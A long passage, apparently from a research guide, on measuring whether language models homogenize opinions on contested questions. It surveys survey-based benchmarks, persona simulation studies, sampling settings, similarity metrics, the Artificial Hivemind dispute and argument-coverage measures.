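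The last category includes contested questions, but it also includes others, such as what to give for Mother's Day. A model that recommends flowers to everyone is dull, but it isn't taking a side in a dispute. Many topics, such as car-free streets, raise both factual and contested questions, and a tester who asks both at once won't know which one the model answered.

### Measuring how contested a question is

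Survey answers can help check whether a question is contested. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, use the variation ratio, which is one minus the share of the most common answer. If 95% of respondents gave the same answer, the ratio would be 0.05. Their human data come from the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US citizens. About 50% of respondents chose the most permissive of five positions on abortion, for a ratio of 0.50. On unauthorized immigrants, 55% chose a conditional path to citizenship, for a ratio of 0.45.

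The ratio can mislead on an agree–disagree scale. If 48% of people agree strongly, 47% agree and 5% disagree, the ratio is 0.52, although 95% are on the same side. Merging the answers on each side first is safer. The tester might then reasonably keep a question if no side has more than 75% of respondents. The cut-off is a judgment call, so the tester should fix it before looking at the model's answers.

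A wide spread of answers doesn't make a question contested, because people also answer differently when their circumstances differ or when some of them have the facts wrong. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, has asked Americans how often they worry about debt and how well "physically strong" describes them. Answers to both vary, but not because people disagree with each other. Researchers have to read the questions and remove ones like these, and they draw the line in different places. The World Values Survey covers dozens of countries. From its latest wave, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) kept 144 questions as matters of opinion, while *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept 223.

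Experts are less likely than other people to disagree out of ignorance, so their disagreement is better evidence that a question is contested. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the survey answers of 277 professional philosophers and put them on a scale from 0 to 1, where the largest possible variance is 0.25. The variance was 0.002 on the question about other minds, on which nearly all the philosophers agreed, and 0.17 on arguments for the existence of God.

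### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

Two benchmarks from 2023 set the pattern for comparing models with survey respondents. Their results are for models that are now several generations old, but later studies still use the benchmarks' questions and scores.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls, along with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. They gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, rather than collecting written answers. They then excluded refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

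They compared the result with people's answers using the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving all the answers by one step on the scale counts as 1. With N ordered options the largest possible distance is N − 1, so their score is

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W(model, people) / (N − 1)]

and 1 is a perfect match. The distance takes account of order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores better than one that answers "not at all".

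Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, did worse than an older model with only pretraining. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Prompting models to answer as a member of a particular group helped most of them a little, but the gaps between groups remained.

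In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach across countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model and scored its similarity to human answers as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This score also runs from 0 to 1 but ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

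They also found that the model's answers concentrated on one option. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. The model was far more one-sided than even the public it most resembled.

### How an average can reward the majority answer

Both benchmarks average a score over questions, and a model can get a good average while only ever giving the majority view. Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions. On eight of them, 95% of people give the same answer, and on the other two people split 55–45. One model always gives the majority answer. Another matches the 55–45 splits exactly but is too divided on the other eight questions, splitting 75–25. With two options, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the share of people who say yes and the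 model's share of yes answers.

| | Eight settled questions | Two contested questions | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-only model | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Model with some spread | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The majority-only model gets the best score because settled questions outnumber contested ones, and always giving the majority view is nearly right on settled questions. On the contested questions, it never gives the view that 45% of people hold.

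Removing the settled questions helps, but on longer scales a model that always gives the same answer can still get a high alignment score. Suppose people split 20–50–20–10 from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", and a model always answers "support". To match them, the model would have to move 40% of its answers by one step and 10% by two, so W is 0.6. Dividing by 3 and subtracting from 1 gives an alignment of 0.80, even though half of the people chose a different answer and 30% were opposed.

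Wu and Bodhwani give a similar warning about total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. If people split 70–20–10 among three answers and a model splits 70–30–0, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives an answer that one person in ten gives. They recommend reporting separately whether the model still gives such minority answers. For homogenization, it also makes sense to report contested questions separately and to compare the model's within-question variation with people's. The majority-only model would have zero variance on each of the two contested questions, where the human variance is about 0.25.

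### What newer work finds

Models newer than those of 2023 still concentrate their answers on one option. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o answer OpinionQA questions as people with a stated race, sex, age, education, income and party. They ran 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, and in 57% of the combinations the model gave the same answer all 50 times.

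They then had the model answer 100 questions as 100 different people and pooled the results. The total variation distance from the real survey averaged 0.46. When they instead asked GPT-4o to state what percentage of the public would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22. So the model could roughly estimate how opinion was divided, but its answers as individual people didn't reproduce that division.

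Liu and colleagues report a high average alignment score for GPT-5, 0.86 across 66 countries, using the OpinionQA formula. They asked each model to write out percentages for the options, so the score measures how well GPT-5 can describe opinion. When users ask GPT-5 for advice, it doesn't normally answer with percentages.

*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) shows that variance can also fail to detect answers concentrated on a few options. It gave models a six-item questionnaire on how people make choices, with five options per item and no description of a respondent. The models chose the midpoint 60% of the time and one of the two extremes otherwise. Because the extremes are far apart, the variance looked about normal, but the entropy was 1.24 bits, against 2.20 for people. Variance is still useful on an ordered scale, but this result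 is a good reason to look at the counts for each option as well.

### Models standing in for survey respondents

Much of the evidence on narrowed opinion comes from social scientists testing whether a model can replace survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, have it answer as that person, and compare its answers with those of real respondents.

#### American subgroups

Li and colleagues described 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion to GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1, and asked each one about abortion and immigration. They report severe homogenization within the subgroups and offer an explanation for it. If a share pᵢ of a group holds view i, and the model gives that view with probability qᵢ, the chance that the model matches a random member is

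match rate = Σ pᵢqᵢ

The average share of group members whose views match a model's answers can't exceed the share who hold the most common view, and a model reaches that maximum by always giving that view. In a group split 60–40, a model that always gives the majority view matches 60% of members. A model that answers in the group's true proportions matches 52% on average, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

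On immigration, with subgroups weighted by their share of the population, GPT-4 had a match rate of 0.55. Answering in the same proportions as people would have scored 0.45, and always giving each subgroup's most common answer would have scored 0.59. On abortion the gap was smaller: GPT-4 scored 0.49, and answering in people's proportions would have scored 0.44. A model can beat the score for answering in people's proportions only if its answers are more concentrated than theirs, so ranking models by match rate rewards the loss of minority views.

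This is less certain as an explanation of how models come to behave this way. The argument fits post-training better than pretraining, because pretraining rewards a model for reproducing the proportions of views in its training text, not for matching individuals.

Small subgroups also weaken the human comparison. The 395 subgroups share about 6,500 respondents, an average of 16 each, and some have far fewer. A subgroup with one respondent looks unanimous even if the people it represents disagree. When every subgroup counts equally, reproducing people's answer proportions on immigration gives a score of 0.67 instead of 0.45, probably largely because of these tiny groups.

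More detailed descriptions did not make the models more faithful. When the description gave no attributes, only sex, or sex with race and education, GPT-4's most common answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to choose. When the description also included religion, the most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

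#### Philosophers

Shi and Haupt gave seven models the profiles of their 277 philosophers, including specialisms and where they had studied, and asked the models 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, a large survey of the profession. The average variance in answers to a question was 0.062 for the philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every philosopher the same answer on 10 questions.

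Some of this gap comes from the design. Shi and Haupt set the models' randomness to its minimum, which removes nearly all repeat variation, while the philosophers' figure includes any tendency to answer differently on another day. Ahn and colleagues found that this kind of instability made up about 39% of the variation among ordinary survey respondents. If philosophers were equally changeable, their stable variance would be about 0.038. Two of the seven models exceed that figure, and the other five are at 0.029 or less. Philosophers probably hold steadier views on philosophy than the public does on survey questions, so the true gap is likely larger than this adjustment implies. The philosophers also left 81% of the questions unanswered, and those who chose to answer may not be typical.

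The models' answers varied less overall than the philosophers' did, but they exaggerated the differences between specialisms. In the full PhilPapers Survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy favoured an Aristotelian account of practical reason by 26 percentage points more than others did. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points. Suchecki and Florès's simulations of Europeans also exaggerated the differences between groups.

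#### Nineteen cultures

Xu and colleagues used the World Values Survey to study 18 models and 19 cultures. In the main test, each model answered as five people, one each from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The diversity score is the average distance between pairs of these respondents over all 223 questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The countries themselves scored 44.07. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest with 36.12, GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, and the lowest score was 20.44. Chance alone produced scores of 7 to 15, so the real differences between the simulated cultures may be smaller than the models' scores suggest.

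Diversity had almost no correlation with alignment, the similarity between each simulated person and their own country (r = −0.12). With only 18 models, the plausible range for this correlation is wide (−0.56 to 0.37), but alignment is still not a safe substitute for measuring diversity. Grok 3, for example, scored well on alignment even though its five simulated people gave similar answers.

The figure of 44.07 also needs careful interpretation, because Xu and colleagues represent each country by its most common answer to each question. This removes disagreement within countries and can exaggerate or hide differences between them. Two countries that split 51–49 and 49–51 on a yes-or-no question count as complete opposites, while countries that split 51–49 and 99–1 count as identical. The models fell short of the gap between countries' most common answers, which may be larger or smaller than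 the gap between the countries' people.

### Imitating a conservative and answering one

None of these studies shows what a chatbot tells real users. When a tester writes "you are a conservative" and asks about car-free streets, the model has to predict what a conservative would say. If a conservative resident asks the same question, the model has to help that person, and it might argue for more car-free streets, set out both sides or flatter the resident. It could imitate conservatives perfectly and still give all its users the same advice. The resident may not have mentioned their politics at all, and researchers would need a separate test to see whether the hints users do give change the answer.

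Durmus and colleagues found that a model's default answer can differ greatly from its answer about a particular country. When they asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When they asked how someone from Russia would answer, this rose to 73.9%. A Russian who asked the question in English without mentioning Russia would have received the default response. Asking in Russian might not have changed much, because across the whole question set the answers in Russian still resembled American and European opinion more than Russian opinion. Liu and colleagues later found that asking in a country's language usually did bring models closer to its opinion, though this result again concerns the percentages the models stated.

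The Russian prompt also wasn't accurate. About 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable", so the model went from 30 points too low without the prompt to 43 points too high with it. Wu and Bodhwani credit a model only if giving it a perspective shrinks its distance from the group's real answers, and on this option the distance grew.

Giving a model a persona doesn't reliably restore variety either. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) counted the survey questions on which a model gave only one answer, and found 10 without a persona, 10 when the model answered as a conservative, and 17 when it answered as a liberal. Persona tests are a fair way to measure steerable pluralism, but they can't replace measuring variation across users.

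### Whose disagreement to compare with

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three human references: a whole population, a set of countries, and subgroups within a population. Experts, such as the philosophers in Shi and Haupt's study, are a fourth, and each reference supports a different claim.

| Human reference | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One whole population | The model's answers vary less than this public's | Which groups' views go missing |
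| Several countries | The model is closer to some publics than to others | Disagreement inside each country |
| Subgroups | The model omits or caricatures a particular group's views | The true split in groups with few respondents |
| Experts | Informed people still disagree | What the public thinks |

Data on a whole population is usually enough to show whether a model gives everyone one view. If a public splits 55–45 and the model takes one side 99% of the time, its answers are clearly less varied than the public's opinions. But only subgroup data can show how that 55–45 split arises. Two parties might each be nearly unanimous and opposed to each other, or both might be split about evenly. A model that gave each party's supporters their party's majority view would represent people fairly well in the first case, but in the second it would leave out almost half of the opinion in both parties.

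Comparisons between countries suit claims about whose opinions a model favours. Wu and Bodhwani note that apparent national differences can come from translation or from how each survey reached people. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging answers within a country hides its internal disagreement. A model could match a country's average on a scale by giving everyone the middle option.

Subgroups need many respondents. With a true split of 50–50, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people, about 10 for 100, and about 25 for 16, the average in Li and colleagues' data. A 20-point gap between a model and a group of 16 could therefore be sampling error. Wu and Bodhwani also advise including questions on which groups agree, since a model that produces different answers for those groups is stereotyping.

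Experts are the right comparison for a claim about expert disagreement. But philosophers differ from the public in education and interests, so their 55–45 split on a question doesn't show how often a chatbot should give each answer.

A tester can use people's answers to find out how much disagreement exists without requiring a model to reproduce it in the same proportions. Santurkar and colleagues offer OpinionQA as a probe, not a benchmark to optimize, partly because matching a population would include matching its racism. Survey respondents can only choose among the options that the designers thought of. When the model's answers are free text, debate essays by people can supply views that the survey options leave out.

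## Collecting answers and scoring how much they differ

After choosing contested questions and a human comparison, a tester collects the model's answers and scores how much they differ. The question format, sampling settings and scoring method can each make the same model look varied or uniform.

### Multiple choice or free text

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score and to compare with survey responses. But people rarely give a chatbot a list of options, and the format can determine whether the model takes a side.

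In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 divisive questions about history, politics and religion, 50 times each, and recorded the majority response to each question. The experiment was about persuasion, but its baseline results, recorded before the models saw any arguments, show how much the question format matters. When the prompt asked for a yes or no, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was neutral on 57% of the questions, usually because it declined to answer or gave both sides. When the prompt asked whether it agreed or disagreed, it was neutral on 33%. Mistral 7B went from 100% neutral to 30%, while Llama 3.3 70B took a side on every question in both formats. But when the prompt stated an opinion and asked the model to confirm it with a yes or no, all five models were neutral on every question.

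Recording only the majority response hides how evenly a model's 50 answers were split. Reducing a country to its most common answer has the same problem.

In free text, a model can give reasons, mention other views or decline, as it would with a user. Free text is therefore better evidence of what users read, although it is harder to score. A tester who also wants to compare the model with survey respondents can use both formats and report the results separately.

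### Temperature and the number of repeats

Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a language model favours likely words when it draws the next one. At temperature T, the model raises each word's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model that answers in one word says "yes" 80% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.3 it says "yes" 99% of the time, so a tester who chose the lower setting would find near-unanimity created largely by that setting.

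Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely words. With top-p at 0.9, the software draws only from the most likely words, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least 0.9. If "yes" has a probability of 0.95, the model never outputs "no". The effect on longer answers is harder to predict because the settings apply to every word, but a minority view that depends on an unlikely opening can disappear in the same way.

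Temperature can have a large effect. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared people's ideas for using a rope with those of five models. On average, the models' ideas came close to about 21% of the human ideas at temperature 0.3 and about 50% at temperature 1.

A test of what users receive should use the product's sampling settings, though outsiders often can't see them. Researchers comparing models should keep the settings the same across models where possible. Schaeffer and colleagues used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 for most of their models, but set only the temperature for Anthropic's because Anthropic advises developers against setting both.

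The number of repeats determines which minority views a test can find. If a model expresses a view with probability p, the chance that the view never appears in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is 60% with 10 answers and 8% with 50. Getting the chance below 5% takes 59 answers. Each repeat should be a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers may stay consistent with them or avoid repeating them. Variances estimated from few repeats need the small-sample correction.

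### Wordings, refusals and two-sided answers

Answers can vary with a question's wording as well as by chance, so a tester should ask each version several times and record which version produced each answer. Otherwise, a model that always argues for a congestion charge when the question begins "Should the city" and always argues against one when it begins "Is it fair to" would seem to pick a side at random.

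Rewording a prompt doesn't always matter much. Schaeffer and colleagues gave 13 models the prompts "Write a metaphor about time" and "Write a metaphor involving time". Variety across the whole pool was modestly higher with "involving", but variety within each model did not rise comparably. Cisneros-Velarde's results suggest that it is safer to expect larger effects with contested questions.

The table below shows invented results for 100 answers to each question, with each of five wordings asked 20 times. The last column gives the lowest and highest shares in favour across the five wordings, counting only answers that take a side.

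| Question | For | Against | Both sides | Refused | Range across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand car-free streets | 72 | 3 | 25 | 0 | 93–100% for |
| Introduce a congestion charge | 40 | 38 | 20 | 2 | 0–100% for |
| Limit holiday lets | 6 | 4 | 30 | 60 | Too few answers |

A single variance for each question would hide how often the model declines or presents both sides, and how much its answers depend on the wording. On car-free streets, the model favours expansion in 96% of the answers that take a side, but a quarter of its answers present both sides. Its answers on the congestion charge look evenly split only because different wordings draw opposite answers. On holiday lets, only ten of 100 answers take a side, and they split six to four. The main finding there is that the model usually declines.

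Unusable answers need their own category, since nonsense can score as very diverse. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared maths problems and essay feedback from six models with human-written material, scoring only outputs that met basic standards such as being understandable and relevant. Three language models judged whether outputs met these standards. The researchers reviewed all 1,616 maths problems on which these judges disagreed and overturned the majority decision in 26% of them, so even a basic quality check needs some human review.

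### Four ways to score the answers

Consider three invented answers about car-free streets:

- A: "The city should expand car-free streets because they make the air cleaner."
- B: "The city should not expand car-free streets because they make deliveries harder."
- C: "Closing more roads to traffic would reduce pollution for residents."

A and B take opposite sides but have nine words in common, while A and C make the same argument without sharing any words. Scoring by vocabulary would place A much closer to B than to C.

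| Method | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Words or short phrases that answers share | Paraphrases, and small words such as "not" that reverse a position |
| Embedding similarity | Numerical representations of meaning | Opposite views on the same topic, which can look alike |
| Stance labels | The position of each answer, as judged by a model | Differences in reasons and framing |
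| Separate opinions | The individual claims or arguments in each answer | How much weight each claim has, and whether the answer endorses it |

Self-BLEU, a common measure of word overlap, averages how many short word sequences each pair of answers shares. It takes little compute, and anyone can check it by hand. It finds stock phrases well but is a poor measure of opinion.

**Embedding similarity.** An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which defines a direction in space. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 when they are the same and, in practice, close to 0 for unrelated texts. Many paraphrases score high, but the score depends on topic, format and style as well as ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the measure on pairs of answers. A pair that expressed the same idea had a higher similarity than a pair that didn't about 73%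 of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

**Stance labels.** Another language model can read each answer and assign it a position. If the labels are right, they capture the differences in opinion that a homogenization test is meant to measure. Tan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the kind of work each maths problem or comment asked of a student, and checked 100 outputs per task by hand. They agreed with 88% of its labels for maths problems, 96% for the kind of revision a comment requested, and 92% for the comment's rhetorical strategy. These categories aren't political stances, so the figures don't show how well a model would label a hedged answer about a congestion charge.

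Even a fairly accurate judge can add variation that isn't in the answers. If a model argues for one side every time and a judge mislabels 10% of its answers at random, the labels have a variance of 0.09, more than a third of the maximum of 0.25 for a yes-or-no question. Systematic errors can instead hide the model's one-sidedness, since a judge that shares the model's leanings might label one-sided answers as neutral.

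Simple agreement rates can also make a judge look more accurate than it is when one label dominates. In the teaching study, 81% of the maths problems that models wrote when prompted directly asked students to compute something, so a judge that always chose "compute" would label 81% of them correctly. Tan and colleagues checked a stratified sample, which may have limited this effect. A statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, accounts for it directly. People should check labels for every stance, including rare ones.

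An answer often contains several arguments, which a single stance label cannot represent. Yang and colleagues describe PluralEval, a benchmark that extracts individual opinions from online discussions, groups those with the same meaning, and has a model judge which of these grouped opinions an answer expresses. This method suits answers that argue both sides. It is also the basis for the unique-argument rate, one test of whether a model repeats itself.

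The number of opinions depends on how finely one divides them. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read 750 metaphors about time, and it found 49 distinct points among those that compared time to a river, which would count as a single idea if one counted comparisons instead. A second copy of the model, which saw only the text, relabelled 100 of the metaphors. Once synonyms were merged, its main comparison was always among the original labels. Because both readers were the same model, this shows that the labels are consistent, but not that people would agree with them.

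### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

A dispute over the Artificial Hivemind paper centres on the choice of score and comparison. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 requests that allow many good answers from WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported 25 of the models in detail. They drew 50 answers from each model to each request, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and averaged the embedding similarity over all pairs of those answers.

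The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while random pairs from the whole collection of answers had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. In the paper's best-known example, metaphors about time from 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference (Allen School, 2026).

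Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined these claims in September 2026, partly with answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared. They first reproduced the original baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extraordinary. But the two answers in such a pair might be about entirely different subjects, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the air.

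They then measured how similar answers to the same prompt were when the answers expressed different ideas, such as the metaphors "time is a river" and "time is a thief." They identified different ideas in two ways, which gave similar results.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (grouped by embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |
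| Same prompt, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |

A similarity above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea, and the threshold doesn't carry over between embedding models. For the same texts, the average similarity of answers from one model to one prompt was 0.805 with OpenAI's embeddings and 0.831 with Google's.

#### What survives

Some of the effect remains under the stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. That is about 1.9 times the share among different-idea pairs under the embedding method and 3.1 times the share under the labelling method. These ratios are approximate because the 61% comes from a run with a different sampling method (min-p) and different models and prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the figures with ordinary sampling are at least as high.

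The metaphors about time are also highly concentrated, although describing them as two clusters is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons. The percentages total more than 100 because some answers contained several metaphors. In the original answers, the river was even more common, at 90.2%, and weaving appeared in only 3.3%.

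Much of the tail came from 132 answers, all from five of the 15 models, that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one. Excluding these answers raises the river's share to 85.1% and lowers the effective number of metaphors (the number of equally common ones that would give the same entropy) from 6.2 to 1.9. Listing several metaphors affects the scores in the same way as giving a two-sided answer. The models look moderately varied if every metaphor listed is counted, but very repetitive if only answers that choose one are.

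Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and a group of human writers might use it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdsourced answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of them and did not use the results. Their baseline consists entirely of model answers, so it includes any style the models share.

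#### Pooled scores and missing comparisons

A similarity score pooled across topics also reveals little about how much a model repeats itself, because few of the pairs it averages come from the same question. If one model gives 50 answers to each of 100 questions, only about 1% of all pairs do. Suppose answers to different questions have an average similarity of 0.11, the baseline. The pooled average would be about 0.116 if the model gave a different idea every time it answered the same question, with a similarity of 0.70 between those answers, and about 0.119 if it gave the same answer word for word all 50 times.

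Averaging within each question avoids this problem, but an average over questions can still hide large differences between them. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how often the most common idea appeared for each of 12 topics. It accounted for about 72% of metaphors about change, 68% about time and 23% about nature. Time was one of the least varied topics, so it was a favourable example for the original claim.

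In the Hivemind paper, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and found that about eight of the 25 models had contributed to them. The number would be one if every model wrote in a completely distinctive way, and about 22 if all the models were interchangeable. The paper gives no baseline, such as the number for 25 different human writers, so it is hard to tell whether eight is high.

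For contested questions, a tester could calibrate an embedding similarity score with human-written arguments for and against each proposal. If opposing arguments about car-free streets typically have a similarity of 0.75, a score of 0.8 among the model's answers is no evidence that they take the same side. Labeling each answer's stance would show more directly whether they do.

### A matched sample of people

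Yang and colleagues provide the kind of human comparison that the Hivemind dispute lacks. They use three equally large sets of responses: a reference set from people, a second set from other people, and a set from a model. An embedding model places all of them in the same space, and two responses match if they lie within a chosen distance of each other. They then calculate

coverage = share of reference responses that match at least one model response

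in-boundary rate = share of model responses that match at least one reference response

They illustrate this with uses for a rope. Four people suggest "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model generates "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". Its cattle response matches both human lasso responses and its swing response matches the human one, so three of the four human responses are matched and coverage is 3/4. Two of the model's three responses match a human one, so its in-boundary rate is 2/3.

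The two measures detect different failures. A model that repeated one typical human idea would have a perfect in-boundary rate but low coverage, while one that produced strange responses might score low on both.

The second human set shows what coverage to expect from an equally large group of people. The sets need to be the same size because more responses usually give higher coverage. The table averages over five models and two temperatures.

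| Task | Coverage, models | Coverage, people | In-boundary, models | In-boundary, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Lists of ten unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The models' responses usually stayed within the range of human responses, but they covered about half as much of it as people's did, or less. The gap was largest for unusual responses. When several models were combined, each additional model added less coverage than the one before, and the combined set still covered less than the human responses.

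The exact values depend on the distance cutoff for counting a match. The models' coverage stayed below the human figure on every task, but for the rope ideas it was 21% of that figure with a stricter cutoff and 60% with a looser one. The models were fairly small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models. The fan fiction comparison is less fair than the other two because the people had written for a fan site, while the models had responded to a prompt.

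Two people and two language models judged the similarity of 600 pairs of responses, with moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.49). They found 77% of the matching pairs of human and model ideas for the rope clearly similar, compared with 23% of the pairs that didn't match. For fan fiction, they found clearly similar events in only 32% of matching pairs. Closeness in an embedding space therefore measures similarity well for short ideas but less well for long texts, and most answers to contested questions are long.

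Yang and colleagues calculate coverage by counting responses, so a common idea counts every time someone gives it. For opinion homogenization, the share of distinct views covered is more informative, alongside how many people hold each missing view. In the rope example, people had three distinct ideas (lasso, swing and belt) and the model reached two of them, so coverage would be 2/3 of ideas instead of 3/4 of responses. The difference grows when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% hold another, a model that only ever gives the majority view covers 90% of the responses but half of the views.

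### When surface variety misleads

Even with a human comparison, a tester can mistake variety in vocabulary for variety in content. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay, and drew up to ten samples per task. It measured how varied the vocabulary was within each text and compared the results with human emails, blog posts, tweets and chat messages from before ChatGPT. Every model had a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in all four domains.

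The same models often began their samples for one task with the same five words. The repetition score runs from 0, when no two samples start alike, to 100, when all of them do, and the models ranged from 25 to 91. Mistral Large, which scored 91, used its most common opening in about 92% of samples for a typical task, although its vocabulary was about as varied as the other models'. Greetings such as "Hi Carol" explained little of this repetition, since removing them lowered its score only to 90.

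These results are compatible because texts can each use a varied vocabulary and still open the same way. The human collections are a weak comparison, since their writers weren't responding to the same tasks and many of the texts were much shorter. Shared openings also don't prove that the rest of the content was the same.

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of surface details by masking them. In maths problems, they replaced names, numbers and variables with placeholders. In feedback on essays, they replaced suggested wording and quotations from the student. They measured embedding similarity again for both the models and the people.

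| Material | Models' excess similarity before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| Essay feedback | 27–50% | 48–59% |
| Maths problems | 41–112% | 17–60% |

The figures show how much more alike the models' outputs were than the human ones, across six models. In essay feedback, masking widened the gap, so quotations and suggested wording had made the models look more varied than they were. In maths, masking narrowed the gap because names and numbers had provided much of the variety in the human problems, so the unmasked scores had exaggerated the models' disadvantage. Placeholders also raise similarity by adding identical text to every output, so masking both model and human outputs is important.

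Labelling the problems by content was more informative than either set of scores. About 49% of the human maths problems required students to compute something, compared with 81% of the models' problems. Analysing someone's reasoning and connecting two representations each featured in less than 1% of the models' problems. Prompting for more diversity reduced word overlap in the maths problems from the strongest models, but 25–51% of the improvement disappeared after masking.

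Measuring word overlap can make a chatbot's answers to contested questions look more tailored to each user than they are. For example, a chatbot might mention the market square to a shopkeeper and the local school to a parent, but give both the same argument for car-free streets. Masking place names and user-supplied details before comparing answers removes some of this false variety, and labeling each answer's stance shows whether the advice itself has changed.

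## Testing whether a model repeats one view on a question

A model repeats one view on a contested question if, when asked without any user context, it nearly always takes the same side and argues for it in the same way. Testers can detect this by labeling the stance of each response and counting the distinct arguments across responses. They must analyze each question separately and distinguish a model's agreement with itself from agreement between models.

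### Argument Collapse

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by people and by models on the same debates. Of the human essays, 1,039 come from 195 debates in *Room for Debate*, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018 and put each question to several invited writers. These essays have a median length of 352 words. Another 448, with a median of 1,150 words, come from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, a magazine that commissions replies to a lead essay. The study excludes questions whose answers change within about a year, because a model might answer those differently just because its information is older.

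Five models, one each from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote 23,381 essays under three conditions. In the plain condition, a model saw only the question and wrote each essay in a separate request. In the diversified condition, it wrote a set of essays in one reply, with instructions to make them as different as possible. In the position-guided condition, it received one human writer's main argument, biography and tone, and wrote from that person's perspective.

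Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument of each essay. It then compared pairs of main arguments from the same debate and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The first two labels count as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand. Gemini chose the same label as one researcher for only 69% of the pairs and the same label as the other for 63%, but it agreed with each of them 93% of the time on whether a pair matched.

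#### The unique rate

The main measure is the share of arguments that have no match in a sample of m arguments from the same group. If a group G contains g arguments, and argument i matches dᵢ of the others, then

U_m(G) = (1/g) × Σᵢ C(g − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(g − 1, m − 1)

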